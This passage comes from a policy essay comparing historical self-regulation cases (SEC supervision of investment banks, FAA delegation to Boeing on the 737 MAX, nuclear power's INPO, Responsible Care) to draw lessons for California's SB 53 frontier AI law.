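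The SEC directly supervised five banks under the program: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, and JP Morgan bought it with government support. By the end of September, Lehman had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the program that month and called it "fundamentally flawed".

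The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) examined what had gone wrong with the supervision. Its most important finding for frontier AI is that Bear Stearns collapsed even though it met the program's capital and liquidity requirements. According to the report, this raises questions about whether those requirements were adequate. It also found that the bank did not comply with the spirit of some international banking standards.

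The SEC's staff also saw that Bear Stearns held more mortgage securities than its internal limits allowed, had borrowed heavily, and had too few risk managers, who sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages. They didn't make the bank reduce any of these risks. The SEC had also admitted four of the five banks before it finished inspecting them, and it let the banks' internal auditors do critical work that its rules assigned to outside auditors. About 13 people monitored the banks, and another seven handled inspections.

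The inspector general did not try to establish why Bear Stearns collapsed, so the report doesn't prove that better supervision would have saved it. Cox blamed a sudden loss of confidence. The voluntary design also can't explain the whole financial crisis. Taylor and Wolak point out that large commercial banks took excessive risks under mandatory supervision, and so did Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that bought and guaranteed home loans.

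Capture is also much better documented at Fannie Mae than in any of the AI laws. Taylor and Wolak draw on a book by Gretchen Morgenson and Joshua Rosner, which describes how the company found jobs for politicians' friends and relatives and got officials to have critical reports rewritten. Taylor and Wolak note that nobody has found comparable evidence about the Wall Street banks and their regulators.

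A bank's risk model and a developer's safety framework have a similar weakness, because the company chooses how its own risk is measured and can satisfy the regulator while in serious danger. The SEC was better placed than California, since it received regular financial reports and could inspect the banks' books. It saw the warning signs and didn't act on them, whereas California might never see such signs at an AI developer.

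The banks also got a valuable benefit for joining that SB 53 does not give frontier developers, so the SEC had more reason to worry about the banks' enthusiasm than California has to worry about Anthropic's endorsement.

### Boeing's power to approve its own designs

The Federal Aviation Administration has to certify that a new aircraft is safe, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorizes some of the manufacturers' own employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. This saves the government money and spares companies a long wait.

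For decades the arrangement seemed to work. Major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by the early 1990s, even though airlines flew at least ten times as much. In 2011 the National Commission praised the FAA's use of manufacturers' engineers as an example of government and industry "sharing" experts.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A flawed flight-control system, MCAS, contributed to both. The 737 MAX didn't fly passengers again for 20 months, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

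The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA's guidance didn't adequately address new technology in an existing aircraft model, and the agency didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash (AVweb, *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*). The investigators also raised concerns about pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The FAA accepted all 14 of their recommendations.

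The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was harsher in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), blaming Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, its managers for a lack of transparency, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". The committee also said Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the inspector general's report supports the central point that the FAA didn't understand what it was certifying.

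The FAA could ground every 737 MAX in the country, a far more severe sanction than any state has over AI companies, but it did so only after the second crash. Severe penalties are of limited use if the regulator learns about dangers from accidents.

The FAA writes detailed standards based on a century of accidents, and a manufacturer can't sell an airliner until the agency has certified it. SB 53 has neither safeguard and relies at least as heavily on the developer's own knowledge, which makes the aviation case more worrying for frontier AI. But aviation's long-term safety record is excellent, and delegating approvals was part of the system that produced it. The crashes are a much better argument for supervising company experts closely than for doing without them.

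### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who wrote the standard? | Who checked it? | Did one firm's failure hurt the others? | Was there a severe sanction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco law | Congress and the FDA | The FDA | Not much | Yes: the FDA can keep new products off the market |
| Responsible Care before certification | Trade association, with targets set by each company | Each company | Yes, through the industry's reputation | Expulsion, which the association never used |
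| Nuclear power | INPO and the NRC | INPO, the NRC and insurers | Yes, it could have closed the industry | Yes: shutdown or loss of insurance |
| Investment banks | The SEC, using the banks' own models | A small SEC staff | Yes, but governments couldn't let the whole sector close | The SEC could withdraw the capital exemption, but didn't |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The FAA | Largely Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Not much: airlines could buy from Airbus | Yes: grounding, after the second crash |
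| SB 53 | Each developer | No routine checks | Unclear | None in the act |

Nuclear power has the best claim to success, and it is the only case with capable outside inspectors, companies that feared each other's mistakes, and a regulator willing to shut a plant down. The INPO inspectors worked for the industry, so complete independence may matter less than expertise and a reason to be strict. King has similarly concluded from research on self-regulation that effective programs usually have an outside threat behind them and an impartial way to check compliance, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

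SB 53 is more like early Responsible Care than INPO, though its penalty is a small fine rather than expulsion. The Illinois audits will bring that state's law somewhat closer to INPO. Five cases can't show which of the four features matters most, especially since the nuclear industry had nearly all of them at once.

Industry opposition is no better as a guide, because companies sometimes fight laws that require what they already do elsewhere. The National Commission describes how the main American oil trade association resisted mandatory safety management systems for years, although many of its members already used them in the North Sea and Canada. The government made them mandatory only after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010.

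These cases are also a poor sample because they are famous. People study self-regulation after a disaster or when they want a success to copy, so a program that does a little good for 30 years rarely gets a long official report. In 2011, the National Commission chose INPO and the FAA's reliance on Boeing's engineers as success stories, but by 2018 only INPO still looked like one.

INPO's record could change just as suddenly. American reactors ran for roughly 3,000 reactor-years in the three decades after Three Mile Island without another major accident. If the true risk had been one such accident every 3,000 reactor-years, there would still have been a 37% chance of seeing none. A long period without a major accident is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and frontier AI hasn't had such a period.
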